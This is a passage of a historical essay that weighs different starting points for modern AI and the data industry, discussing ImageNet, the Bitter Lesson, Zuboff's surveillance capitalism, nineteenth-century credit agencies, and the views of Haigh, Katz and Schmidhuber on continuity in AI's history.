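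According to *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020), pattern recognition researchers in the 1960s struggled to compare systems that laboratories had tested on different data, and to explain what made their field a separate discipline. They settled on a distinction that students still learn, between supervised learning, which uses examples with the right answers attached, and unsupervised learning, which uses examples without them. They did not think a percentage of correct answers was an adequate way to compare machines, though such a percentage convinced a whole field in 2012.

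A history that treats machine learning as an offshoot of AI therefore leaves out much of machine learning's past. AI researchers started a machine learning workshop in 1981, but the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) finds that the workshop's early papers follow the logic-based AI of the time and read as if they came from another field.

There are some real connections here, though an old idea can resemble a new one without having led to it. LeCun worked on the same kind of problem with his postcode reader as Selfridge did with his As and Os, and much of the work on neural networks took place in engineering schools.

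### Sudden and gradual changes around 2012

Most of what the Toronto team needed had been accumulating for years. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another neural network pioneer, traces deep learning back much further than the 1980s. Banks had been using neural networks to read cheques since 1996. By 2009 researchers were running backpropagation on graphics processors, which trained a network up to 70 times faster, and the first version of ImageNet appeared that year. Hinton and two students spent that summer at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech, and within months they had matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade. Historians of speech recognition could therefore reasonably date the start of modern AI to 2009 rather than 2012.

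Other contestants changed their methods abruptly. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), calls 2012 a turning point and reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013, and almost all in 2014, used deep convolutional networks. Entries based on the older hand-designed measurements still did well in those years, so contestants switched because they had seen something much better, not because the old methods had stopped working.

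In 2012, other researchers could see the result on ImageNet, a test they had chosen themselves. A neural network that worked equally well on a private collection of photographs would probably have persuaded fewer people. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that the field had stigmatised deep learning, and that without benchmarks such as ImageNet acceptance might have taken many more years. This is a guess, and deep learning's success in speech suggests the wait might have been shorter. But it explains why LeCun's claims about his networks had made so little impression before 2012.

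Careers changed more slowly. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. Before 2013, resemblance had no clear relation to how often others cited the new papers. From 2013 on, ten extra points of resemblance were associated with a citation rank about two percentage points lower. Researchers who kept to their old subjects still published slightly more. Previously successful researchers were slower to change, which gave less established ones an opportunity.

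The penalty is real but small, and the model used to estimate it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in citation rank. The model also compares all the years before 2013 with all the years after, so it can't by itself show that the rules changed in 2013 rather than in 2011 or 2015. The same study found that the topics of the two older conferences moved gradually towards those of a new deep learning conference over about a decade.

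*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other approaches faded rapidly after the deep learning boom of about 2014. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that reward accuracy above everything else, since researchers can reliably make a deep network more accurate by making it bigger. Outside computer science, the change came later still. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that publishing on deep learning and AI has grown faster than scientific publishing as a whole since 2015.

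Haigh also says that a new investment frenzy began with the contest victories of these years, although he gives no yearly figures. If he is right, investors responded to 2012 about as quickly as the contestants did, while many established researchers took years to do so.

### Four later starting dates

Readers who know AI mainly through chatbots may find 2012 too early. Each later candidate date also built on earlier work.

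| Date | Event | What changed | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The transformer | The design of the network | Deep learning and backpropagation |
| 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | Size: 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as the 2012 network | The transformer |
| 2022 | ChatGPT | Public use | Large language models |
| 2024–2026 | Reasoning models and agents | Models work through many steps before answering, or carry out long tasks with other software | Large language models |

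People who care most about technique may prefer to date modern AI from 2017, with the transformer. Researchers had used different networks for images, speech and text, and many later adopted the transformer for all three. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) examines this unification and its risks. It also cites an article on the 2021 State of AI Report, according to which transformers took machine learning "by storm in 2021", four years after they appeared. Attention, which lets a transformer pick out the relevant parts of its input, came from earlier work on machine translation.

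Those who choose 2020 as the starting point emphasize scale. That year, OpenAI researchers showed that a language model's errors fall predictably as its size, training data and computing power increase. The discovery changed what companies were willing to build, but the improvement it described was smooth. GPT-3 can therefore mark both a break in spending and continuity in performance. In *Read an Excerpt from “Divination Engines”*, Li calls GPT-3 a "massive leap" in scale but denies that the central place of language in machine learning was new. She traces text prediction back to 1913, when the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov tested his theory on the letters in the text of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*.

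ChatGPT matters most to people interested in how the technology is used and in the name "AI". Haigh notes that, until recently, companies had been more likely to promote neural networks as machine learning, deep learning or big data. *From inference to prediction* places a boundary at nearly the same time for a different reason. It dates the first wave of deep learning in the sciences from 2015 to 2021, when researchers could train and report their models and others could in principle replicate them.

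The newest candidates are reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, and the agents that followed. People who choose this period care about how much work a machine can do without supervision. They may be right, but Ceruzzi's chapter on the dot-com years is a warning about judging events so soon. In 2013, for example, few people would have guessed that a new way of translating sentences would soon matter more than recognising photographs.

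### Sutton's repeated pattern

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), describes a recurring pattern in AI rather than a starting date. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claims that for seventy years researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress levels off, and the knowledge even gets in the way. Eventually a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, a general method that can use far more computation. Sutton thinks this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper while researchers plan as if its price will stay the same.

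He has four main examples. In chess, a program that relied on massive search through possible moves beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed measurements like those the losing teams used in 2012.

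Sutton's history contains both continuity and breaks. The price of computation falls steadily, and each specialty changes abruptly when general methods become affordable. In this history, the ImageNet contest is one case among several, and the similarities between these cases matter more than their order.

The pattern fits these four cases well, but Sutton chose them knowing how they ended. A fair test would also include general methods that failed. Widrow's group at Stanford had a learning method in the early 1960s but gave up because the method could not train networks with several layers. Faster computers would not have solved that problem without a better algorithm. Sutton also sets no time limit, so his supporters can always say that a disappointing general method needs more computation.

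Sutton's examples also contain more human knowledge than his lesson suggests. He admits that modern vision networks keep the idea of convolution, which a person built in because objects look much the same wherever they are in a picture. The 2012 network also depended on people who had labelled over a million photographs by hand. Li's research complicates his speech example. Sutton writes as if computation became available and researchers then learned to use it, but IBM committed to statistical methods when a single sentence took all night to process, partly because it had computers to sell.

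These objections still allow a narrower version of the lesson, which is that methods able to use more computation and data have often overtaken hand-built ones where both were plentiful. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that Sutton's insight "keeps winning", but asks which problems it holds for and whether other problems will need different tools. Sutton's essay provides no answer, because all four of its examples are problems on which computation won.

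## Is the data industry new?

The deep networks that won contests from 2012 needed large collections of examples as well as fast computers. By then, internet companies had been recording what people did online for more than a decade. One well-known account dates the data industry to changes at Google in about 2001, while others trace it to American credit agencies of the 1840s or to nineteenth-century statisticians.

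Collecting information about people, using it to predict their behaviour and selling it to others is an old business. Google added a way to make millions of small predictions automatically and find out almost immediately whether they were right.

### Google after the dot-com crash

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, made the case for a break in her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. An extract, Zuboff (2019), *How Google Discovered the Value of Surveillance*, explains that Google's servers recorded the spelling, phrasing, location and click patterns of each search as well as its keywords. At first Google stored these records haphazardly and ignored them. Its engineers then used them to improve search results and to develop products such as spell checking and translation. Zuboff approves of this stage, because everything users gave up came back to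 them as a better service.

The dot-com crash of April 2000 alarmed Google's investors. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, disliked advertising and had written in 1998 that search engines funded by it would favour advertisers over users. In late 2000 they nevertheless told their small advertising team to find ways to make more money, and the company began using its records of users' behaviour to choose advertisements.

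Google's rival Overture already auctioned places in its search listings. Google ranked each advertiser by multiplying the price it offered per click by Google's estimate of how likely users were to click its ad.

| Shop | Price per click | Estimated chance of a click | Expected income each time the advertisement appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 1% | 1 cent |
| B | $0.40 | 5% | 2 cents |

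An auction on price alone would put shop A first. Google would put shop B first and expect to earn twice as much. Better estimates therefore meant more income, and records of past behaviour could improve them. In 2003, three Google computer scientists applied for a patent on building user profiles to target advertisements. The company's revenue grew from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, according to Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*.

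Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for data beyond what a company needs to improve its service. She calls it unprecedented that a company took records of private experience without asking, turned them into predictions and sold the predictions to other businesses. In her account, users are the source of the raw material, rather than customers, workers or even the product. She adds that such a company must keep expanding, because better predictions require more data and more kinds of data.

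Google's revenue growth shows that its new approach worked, but not how much of the gain came from watching individuals. Traffic to the site was also rising quickly, and Google could have estimated the chance of a click from an advertisement's overall click rate, without knowing anything about the person searching.

### The claims for "big data"

Between 2008 and 2012, enthusiasts for "big data" made a different claim, more about knowledge than business. In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, argued that with enough data, scientists could rely on correlations and do without theories. Three Google researchers made a more careful case in 2009 in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data". They argued that language might never have a theory as elegant as those of physics, so researchers should accept its complexity and use as much data as possible. The historian Matthew Jones calls the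 article a key manifesto at the end of his longer history, *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)* (2018).

Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, claimed that the change was in commerce. There was now "a computer in the middle of virtually every transaction", so companies could analyse their records, monitor contracts, personalise their services and run continuous experiments.

Varian's claim is the easiest to defend, because it concerns how widely computers had spread. The three researchers' attitude was older than their article, since IBM's speech group had already chosen data over linguistic theory in the 1970s. But the web supplied far more text: in 2006 Google published word counts from about a trillion words of web pages, 10,000 times as many as in the legal documents IBM had used. Anderson's claim is the weakest, because a correlation in old records can disappear when conditions change,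 and without a theory nobody will know when to expect that.

### From Quetelet to web advertising

Chris Wiggins and Matthew Jones tell a much longer story in *How Data Happened* (2023). They told Hendrix, in *A History of Data from the Age of Reason* (2023), that they start around 1800, although states have counted people for thousands of years, because people then began to apply the methods of astronomy to society.

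The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet calculated averages for height, crime and deaths. Tarnoff (2023) explains in the book review *How Everything Became Data* that Quetelet treated these averages as real things and the average man as an ideal. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", worried that Britain had too few exceptional people to rule its empire. While studying why exceptional parents usually had less exceptional children, he developed regression, a method of predicting one quantity from another that analysts still use.

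Insurance companies applied such figures to their customers. In the late nineteenth century the Prudential hired a statistician, Frederick Hoffman, who took the higher death rate of Black Americans as proof of biological inferiority. He concluded that they should pay more for life insurance or go without it. His advice worsened the conditions he was measuring, because uninsured families fell into hardship when a breadwinner died, and that hardship helped keep the death rate high.

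Punched cards made large sets of records much faster to sort and count. Herman Hollerith built his card machines for the US census of 1890, and companies later used similar equipment for jobs such as the General Electric payroll. In his *New Left Review* essay *The Surveillance Business*, Lucas points out that governments also used punched cards for Nazi concentration camps and for the internment of Japanese Americans. In his view, the machines made it easier for states to do something they had long been doing.

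Wiggins and Jones place their main turning point in the 1940s, when British code-breakers at Bletchley Park combined mathematicians, a large staff and special machines and "made data analysis industrial". The US National Security Agency, founded in 1952, continued this work on a larger scale. By 1955 more than 2,000 listening positions were producing 37 tons of intercepted messages a month, and the agency paid companies to develop ways to store them. American businesses took up computing in the 1960s, and within a decade they had databases of card purchases, flights and car rentals covering millions of people.

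The other important date in the book is 1974, when Senator Sam Ervin proposed a law that would have given Americans control of their personal data in government and company files. Businesses objected, and the Privacy Act that Congress passed covered only the federal government. Wiggins and Jones think the failure to cover companies made their free use of personal data seem natural, which opened the way to web advertising.

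The book gives good evidence that methods and purposes lasted. Regression remained in use after Galton, and lenders and insurers still rank people by risk. The book is less convincing as the history of one industry, because the code-breakers were reading enemy messages rather than sorting customers. Tarnoff complains that it links the history of statistics too loosely to that of computing, though the NSA's spending on storage is one firm link. Wiggins and Jones also argue that the 1940s brought a break. Before then, data gave people power mainly by supporting arguments about what was true, whereas afterwards power came from having the data and the machines to process it.

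### A credit agency and a data broker

Credit reporting offers a more direct comparison with Google. Lewis Tappan, a New York silk wholesaler, sold goods on credit to distant shopkeepers and nearly went bankrupt after the financial panic of 1837. In 1841 he opened the Mercantile Agency to find out which traders were likely to pay. *The Good Consumer* (Lauer, 2008) describes how the agency worked. Local correspondents, most of them lawyers, sent in reports on the traders in their county. Instead of paying them, Tappan referred debt-collection cases to them. Clerks copied the reports into ledgers. Subscribers came to the office with a trader's name, and a clerk read out a summary.

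One report from April 1852 describes Oliver Hutchins, who sold shoes in New York, as "hard scrubbing", industrious and prudent. He had been in business for ten years, owned property and had no debts. Other reports mentioned drinking, gambling or an unhappy marriage. Lauer finds that the reports were used to predict whether a business would succeed and whether a creditor would get paid.

Data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about consumers, are a modern equivalent. The US Federal Trade Commission described them in a 2014 report. Acxiom was one of the largest.

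| | Mercantile Agency, 1840s to 1870s | Acxiom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| People described | Merchants, manufacturers and other traders | About 700 million consumers worldwide |
| Information | Habits, reputation, experience, property and debts | Over 3,000 data segments for nearly every American consumer |
| Sources | Local lawyers, drawing on observation and gossip | Public records and other companies |
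| Main decision | Whether to sell to a trader on credit | Which consumers to send an advertisement |
| Size of operation | Over 300 correspondents in 1844 and over 10,000 by the early 1870s | Computer databases with no local observers |

Subscribers to Lewis Tappan's credit agency bought predictions of other people's behaviour 160 years before Google sold such predictions to advertisers. In both cases the customer is someone other than the person described, who did not ask for a file and may not know what is in it. The agency was also secretive. One correspondent asked for printed return envelopes because he feared that people at the post office would recognise his handwriting. A relative of John Bradstreet, the founder of a rival agency, turned down a job there because he disliked "constantly nosing into other people's business".

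The differences are also large. The report on Hutchins contains about ten statements, and Acxiom had about 300 times as many entries for a typical American. The Mercantile Agency covered people in business, while Acxiom covered almost everyone. But each of the agency's decisions mattered more, because a bad report could ruin a shopkeeper, while a consumer loses little by missing an advertisement.

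The industry grew in several steps between these dates. Organisations that reported on ordinary consumers appeared from 1870. By the 1930s there were hundreds of credit bureaus, and some of the largest, in New York and Boston, each had files on more than a million people, according to a short history in the Press Herald. In the 1950s, the president of the bureaus' trade association said that they had started as protection against bad debts and had become "sales tools", according to a review of Lauer's later book for the American Historical Association. By then they were selling lists of customers. Lucas writes that in the 1970s TRW, an aerospace and electronics company, gathered data on tens of millions of American consumers to sell to lenders.

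Lauer (2017) calls the history of credit surveillance the starting point for understanding how digital companies make money. His evidence for who collected what, and for whom, is strong. He is careful about the effects of this surveillance because most of his sources are credit managers and bureau operators, who had reason to exaggerate how well their systems worked.

### Zuboff's critics

Historians have objected most to the word "unprecedented". In *Surveillance Capitalism*, a draft essay on Zuboff, Lipartito (2021) argues that she ignores centuries of employers watching workers, insurers assessing clients and marketing departments studying the public. The essay also summarises a review by the writer Evgeny Morozov, who thought much of what Zuboff describes was the ordinary capitalist search for new things to sell.

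Lenders and insurers were collecting personal data to predict behaviour long before Google existed. Zuboff has the order backwards when she names insurance and finance among the industries to which Google's methods later spread, though she may be right about insurers who set premiums by tracking how people drive.

Lucas criticises the idea of a surplus. Data does not get used up, so a company never reaches a point where it has enough to improve its service and the rest is extra. The same record of a click can improve search results and help to choose an advertisement. This is a serious problem for Zuboff's theory but less so for her history, since Google did start to use its records for a new purpose in the early 2000s, whether or not anyone can measure a surplus. Lucas also thinks that Zuboff treats the state as too passive. TRW, for example, worked closely with the CIA while building its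 consumer files.

### When scale makes a difference

Lauer and Lipartito collected the historians' reply in *Surveillance Capitalism in America* (2021). The book convinced Shepard, who reviewed it, that the present is exceptional only "in scope and scale, not in kind". Its chapters cover, among other things, plantation managers in the West Indies, private detectives, hotel staff who watched their guests, and late nineteenth-century mail-order companies that sold lists of subscribers. Shepard notes that the book does little to connect these subjects. In its afterword, the historian Sarah Igo warns against applying one concept to such different activities. If any business that watches people counts as surveillance capitalism, historians cannot use the term to date a change in business.

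A large enough difference in scale can also make a new kind of business possible. By 1999 Google was receiving seven million search requests a day. The Mercantile Agency's 10,000 correspondents would each have had to write 700 reports a day to produce as many records. Google also learned much faster. The agency might wait years to find out whether a merchant would fail, and its clerks had no systematic way to use the outcome to improve predictions. Google could see immediately whether someone had clicked and adjust its next estimate, which the agency could not have done by hiring more clerks.

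This is the strongest remaining argument for a break, though it depends more on speed and automation than on Zuboff's idea that companies dispossess people of their experience. Even Lipartito accepts the date. In a 2025 article, also called *Surveillance Capitalism*, he says that Google did not fully recognise how profitable its search data could be until about 2001. He describes surveillance as an infrastructure that businesses and governments have built over more than a century, much as roads, petrol stations and traffic laws grew up around the car. The two positions are compatible, because a new business can depend on infrastructure that was built earlier.

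### Judging models by prediction alone

Google could check a prediction about a click without knowing why the person clicked. Jones's 2018 article traces this practice of judging models by their predictions through several fields after 1945. He takes his main distinction from the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that statistics had two cultures. One assumes that a certain kind of process produced the data and tries to describe that process. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for whatever predicts best.

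Suppose a lender tests two models that predict whether people will repay their loans, using 100 past borrowers whose records it kept aside. The first uses income and earlier debts, shows how much each matters, and is right about 80 borrowers. The second combines hundreds of smaller models in a way nobody can explain, and is right about 86. Someone who wants to understand why people repay will prefer the first model, but anyone who cares only about prediction will choose the second.

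Jones finds the second attitude mostly at the edges of established disciplines, often in laboratories with military money. After the war, academic statisticians in the United States moved towards mathematical theory. In 1962, John Tukey, of Princeton and Bell Labs, called for a separate "data analysis" that would put usefulness before security. Meanwhile, engineers in pattern recognition were developing programs to read the numbers on cheques and find tanks in aerial photographs. In Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues began looking for functions that predicted well instead of trying to describe how data arose. Statisticians in France and Japan began similar movements.

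Many of these researchers had too many variables. Ten yes-or-no facts about a borrower allow 1,024 combinations. Thirty allow more than a billion, so a lender with a million records will have no example of most of them. The usual solution was to discard some facts before the analysis. Breiman, who worked on air pollution and on identifying ships for what he called "spook agencies", preferred decision trees, which divide the records one question at a time, so the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand which facts to discard.

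By the 1990s companies had far more records than they could analyse. One researcher compared a large data store to a "data tomb". People who applied existing methods to these stores called their work data mining, and later names include predictive analytics and data science. Jones therefore shows that a standard of judgement persisted while the names, the users and the size of the databases changed.

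He is less convincing when he says that the return of neural networks around 2012 rested squarely on the acceptance of ensembles. An ensemble combines many models, as the lender's second model does, and in 2009 one won a well-known Netflix contest to predict film ratings. Ensembles probably did help people get used to models they could not interpret. But the error rate on ImageNet gave vision researchers a more direct reason to change their minds.

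### Training data for AI

Training a large language model also means judging it by how well it predicts the next word. Wiggins and Jones discussed ChatGPT with Hendrix a few months after its release. Wiggins said that chatbots were old, but that training one on so much text was new, and that it might reproduce some of that text despite copyright or privacy. Jones thought ChatGPT depended on lax privacy law, a business system that could bear enormous costs, and a great deal of badly paid labour.

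Lipartito's 2025 article on surveillance argues that once data and the means of collecting it exist, people find uses for them that nobody planned. This fits AI well. Most people who put text on the web were writing for readers. Search companies copied the pages to build their indexes, and AI companies later copied them to train models. Lipartito also describes an "iron law" by which the answer to problems with surveillance is more surveillance. For example, if a facial recognition system makes more mistakes on people with darker skin, its makers collect more images of faces.

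AI companies differ from the older data business in other ways. A credit agency or a data broker must know whom a record describes, but a page of text is usually just as useful for training without its author's name. The model is also a general tool rather than a prediction about one person. Writers can also demand payment. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Hutchins could not have made such a claim over his entry in Tappan's ledger, because copyright protects what people write and not the facts about them.

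Conversations with chatbots are closer to the old business, because people may discuss their health or debts while logged in under their own names. A company that uses these conversations only to improve its chatbot is doing what Google did with search records before the crash. If it also uses them to choose advertisements, it is doing what Zuboff objects to. Lucas's criticism applies here too, since one stored conversation can serve both purposes, and we can't tell which a company intends from the amount of data it collects.

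## What connects the AI of 1955 with the AI of today?

John McCarthy, then an assistant professor at Dartmouth College, introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in his 1955 proposal for a workshop the following year. The best-known AI program of that time proved theorems by searching through logical steps using rules people had written. A language model of 2026 predicts text using billions of weights that no person chose. Much of what made such a model possible, including the data industry's practice of copying whatever people put online, developed outside AI.

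Writers who treat the AI of 1955 and the AI of today as one story have connected them through a lasting name, the interests of governments and companies, a chain of techniques, or a network of ideas. The name best explains why people treat AI as one subject. The history of techniques explains more about how today's systems came to work, but much of that history does not involve the AI of 1955.

### A name and a promise

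Haigh writes in *AI History Project*, a page on his website, that he sees "very little technical continuity" in what people have called AI since the 1950s. The applications, sponsors and research questions also changed. Something like a brand lasted, and so did the promise that a revolution was about ten years away.

McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep his distance from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Haigh's slides for a 2023 talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, quote McCarthy's later explanation that he did not want to accept Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as a guru or have to argue with him.

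Even in the 1960s, whether a method was called AI depended only loosely on how it worked. Haigh's *Communications of the ACM* column *Conjoined Twins* gives the example of A*, a route-finding method that the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968 for its robot Shakey. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier invented a closely related method that nobody called AI. Both methods repeatedly extend the most promising of several partial routes. Dijkstra's picks the one with the shortest distance so far, while A* adds an estimate of the distance still to go. Suppose one partial route has covered 4 km with an estimated 10 km left, and another has covered 6 km with an estimated 3 km left. Dijkstra's method extends the first because it is shorter so far, while A* extends the second because its estimated total is 9 km instead of 14. If every estimate is zero, the two methods are identical. Haigh concludes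 that what counted as AI often depended on people, institutions and funding.

Other names in computing did not last as well. Companies promoted "electronic data processing" in the 1950s and "management information systems" from 1959, then replaced these terms with newer ones after they had disappointed people. In the 2020s, companies instead attached an old name, "artificial intelligence", to new technology. Haigh argues in his February 2025 column in Communications of the ACM that they did so because "large language model" sounds technical, whereas everyone has seen artificial intelligence in films.

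The promise that machines will soon match human abilities seems just as durable. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every job in an organisation. In 2024 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, expected machines to reach general human-level intelligence within four or five years.

However, neither the name nor the promise lasted without interruption. By 1977 a leading textbook gave AI the modest aims of making computers more useful and understanding the principles of intelligence. The early ambition returned as "artificial general intelligence", a term popularised by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Neural network researchers, including many of the people who built the present technology, had meanwhile avoided the term AI for years. Soviet researchers of the 1970s used it for work that Americans mostly called human–computer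 interaction. The name is therefore a weaker link than the word "brand" suggests.

Haigh can reply that AI was also an ordinary university subject, with courses, journals and textbooks. The seven textbooks he counted from the 1970s had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford. A small group with shared training could keep a subject together even when its programs had little in common. This account would be wrong if the same techniques had lasted under the name AI throughout, or if AI departments and conferences had broken up and started again. Conference attendance fell in the 1990s, but the departments survived.

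Haigh's book on this subject had not appeared by December 2026. In *History of artificial intelligence*, a January 2025 message to other historians, Haigh (2025) described a book of about 50,000 words, almost entirely about AI before the recent boom. Haigh's home page now lists a book for general readers, covering 1955 to the present, which MIT Press plans to publish in 2027.

### Haigh's verdict on language models

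In the February 2025 column, Haigh called language models "engines of bullshit", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as confident talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. Parts of this verdict were out of date within two years.

Models that write one word at a time have produced new ideas, which Haigh thought unlikely. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

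Haigh also argued that ChatGPT only seemed to reason, and he tested this with the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, because the first choice is wrong two times in three, and in those cases the car must be behind the remaining door. ChatGPT explained this correctly. Haigh then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching does not help, and ChatGPT recommended switching in all six. In one of them, the host opened door 3 and revealed the car, but ChatGPT advised switching to door 2.

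In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues looked for the same kind of weakness with 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question. The fault that Haigh found is now much smaller, but small changes in wording can still expose it.

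His complaint that ChatGPT never admitted ignorance now applies to some models more than others. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

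Haigh also wrote that language models had so far helped productivity mostly by suggesting text to programmers. Infobae (October 2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* that Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions by September 2026. Haigh's forecast that investors will be disappointed may still come true.

These changes affect Haigh's history as well as his view of ChatGPT. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), announcing a talk he gave that October, describes a "rotating cast of technologies", none of which had come close to human-like intelligence. The brand account is most persuasive if the promise keeps failing. If AI delivers much of what Simon promised, historians may say his prediction was several decades early rather than empty hype.

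### Management, war and profit

Most contributors to a 2023 issue of the journal *BJHS Themes* on the history of AI focus more on power than on technology. In the introduction, *Histories of artificial intelligence*, Ali, Dick and colleagues place AI in a "Management Age", which they date from the arrival of the verb "manage" in English in the 1500s. They say that rule-based programs, expert systems and machine learning have little in common technically, but all reflect the same managerial, military and industrial ways of thinking.

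Several articles in the issue show how old aims outlast particular methods. In 1972 a group of AI researchers met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. The historian Rosamund Powell finds that the harms they predicted gradually came about, but through neural networks, which they had not considered. In the Argentine province of Salta, the government and Microsoft built a system in the 2010s to predict teenage pregnancies. Its supporters drew on worries about underpopulation dating back to the nineteenth century.

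"Management" covers far more than AI. General Electric's payroll program of 1954 was a tool of management, and so is an ordinary database of employees. If AI shares its managerial logic with most office software, that logic can't make AI a distinct subject. The starting date is also weak, because people ran estates and armies before English had the word "management". Ali and colleagues call their work a genealogy, which should follow many scattered sources, but they describe a "long and steady expansion" of managerial power. A handful of case studies can't establish that continuity over five centuries.

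Some of the issue's own evidence suggests a motive other than control. The 1950s researchers Mendon-Plasek describes wanted machines that could learn categories of their own and surprise their users. The armed forces or companies may still have found uses for the results.

Yarden Katz's *Artificial Whiteness* (2020) argues, according to Haigh's column on the 1970s in Communications of the ACM, that the apparent technical breaks distract people from AI's consistent service to militarism, American imperialism and capitalism. There is good evidence for the military connection. The Navy paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron, the Air Force and Navy supported Minsky's early work, and in the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together.

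Haigh replies that AI was not exceptional. Military agencies provided about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s and paid for most computing projects. During that decade IBM earned more from custom military systems, such as the computers for SAGE, than from selling its standard computers. The sums for AI were small compared with such projects. Haigh sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions.

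Sums that were small for the Pentagon could still have been most of AI's income. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the military spends $100 million on computing, including $2 million on AI, and civilian agencies give AI another $500,000. AI then receives 2% of the military's computing budget, but that money is 80% of AI's funding. Haigh's comparison, which shows that AI mattered little to the armed forces, is therefore compatible with Katz's view that military support was very important to AI.

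It remains unclear how far military funding shaped the research. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, recalled that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master". ARPA's early contracts did not ask for specific results, which supports Haigh's view of the 1960s. Congress then required a direct military purpose, so Katz may have a better case for the years after 1973. Research proposals and progress reports would be better evidence than funding totals. If they showed that researchers chose much the same topics whoever was paying, Katz's claim would be hard to defend.

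### Schmidhuber's chain of techniques

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) starts in 1676 with Leibniz's chain rule, which gives the effect of a small change through several steps. If a small increase in a weight raises a hidden unit's signal by three times as much, and a small increase in that signal raises the error by twice as much, the error rises by six times the increase in the weight. Backpropagation repeats this multiplication through every layer of a network.

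Schmidhuber counts linear regression, from about 1800, as the first neural network. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 go with the outputs 2, 4 and 5, and we want one weight that turns each input into roughly the right output. The standard regression formula multiplies each input by its output, adds up the results (25), and divides by the sum of the squared inputs (14), which gives about 1.79. A neural network with one weight can instead start at zero and adjust the weight in steps. If each step multiplies every error by its input and adds 0.05 times the total to the weight, the weight becomes 1.25, then about 1.63, 1.74 and 1.77, and keeps approaching 1.79. Both methods fit the same model, but someone who solved the equation in 1800 had no concept of a machine that learns.

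Researchers could already train networks with several layers in the 1960s. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a method that trained one layer at a time. They fitted simple formulas to pairs of inputs, kept the ones that predicted best on separate data, and used their outputs as the inputs to the next layer. They therefore did not have to trace an error back through the whole network, a problem Widrow's group could not solve at about the same time.

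In this account, techniques persist while names, countries and purposes change. But Schmidhuber says that modern neural networks are conceptually closer to cybernetics than to what people have called AI since 1956. Haigh's 2024 column in Communications of the ACM supports this view, since he says that the main approaches to AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics. Tracing a language model's techniques back therefore leads to regression and cybernetics, with little reason to stop at the theorem provers of the 1950s.

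Throughout his history, Schmidhuber pursues a long dispute over credit. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Schmidhuber accuses them of republishing other people's methods without proper credit. For backpropagation he credits Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student who published its modern form in 1970 while studying how rounding errors accumulate in calculations. Hinton replied in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, only to have made it popular by showing clearly that it could learn useful internal representations.

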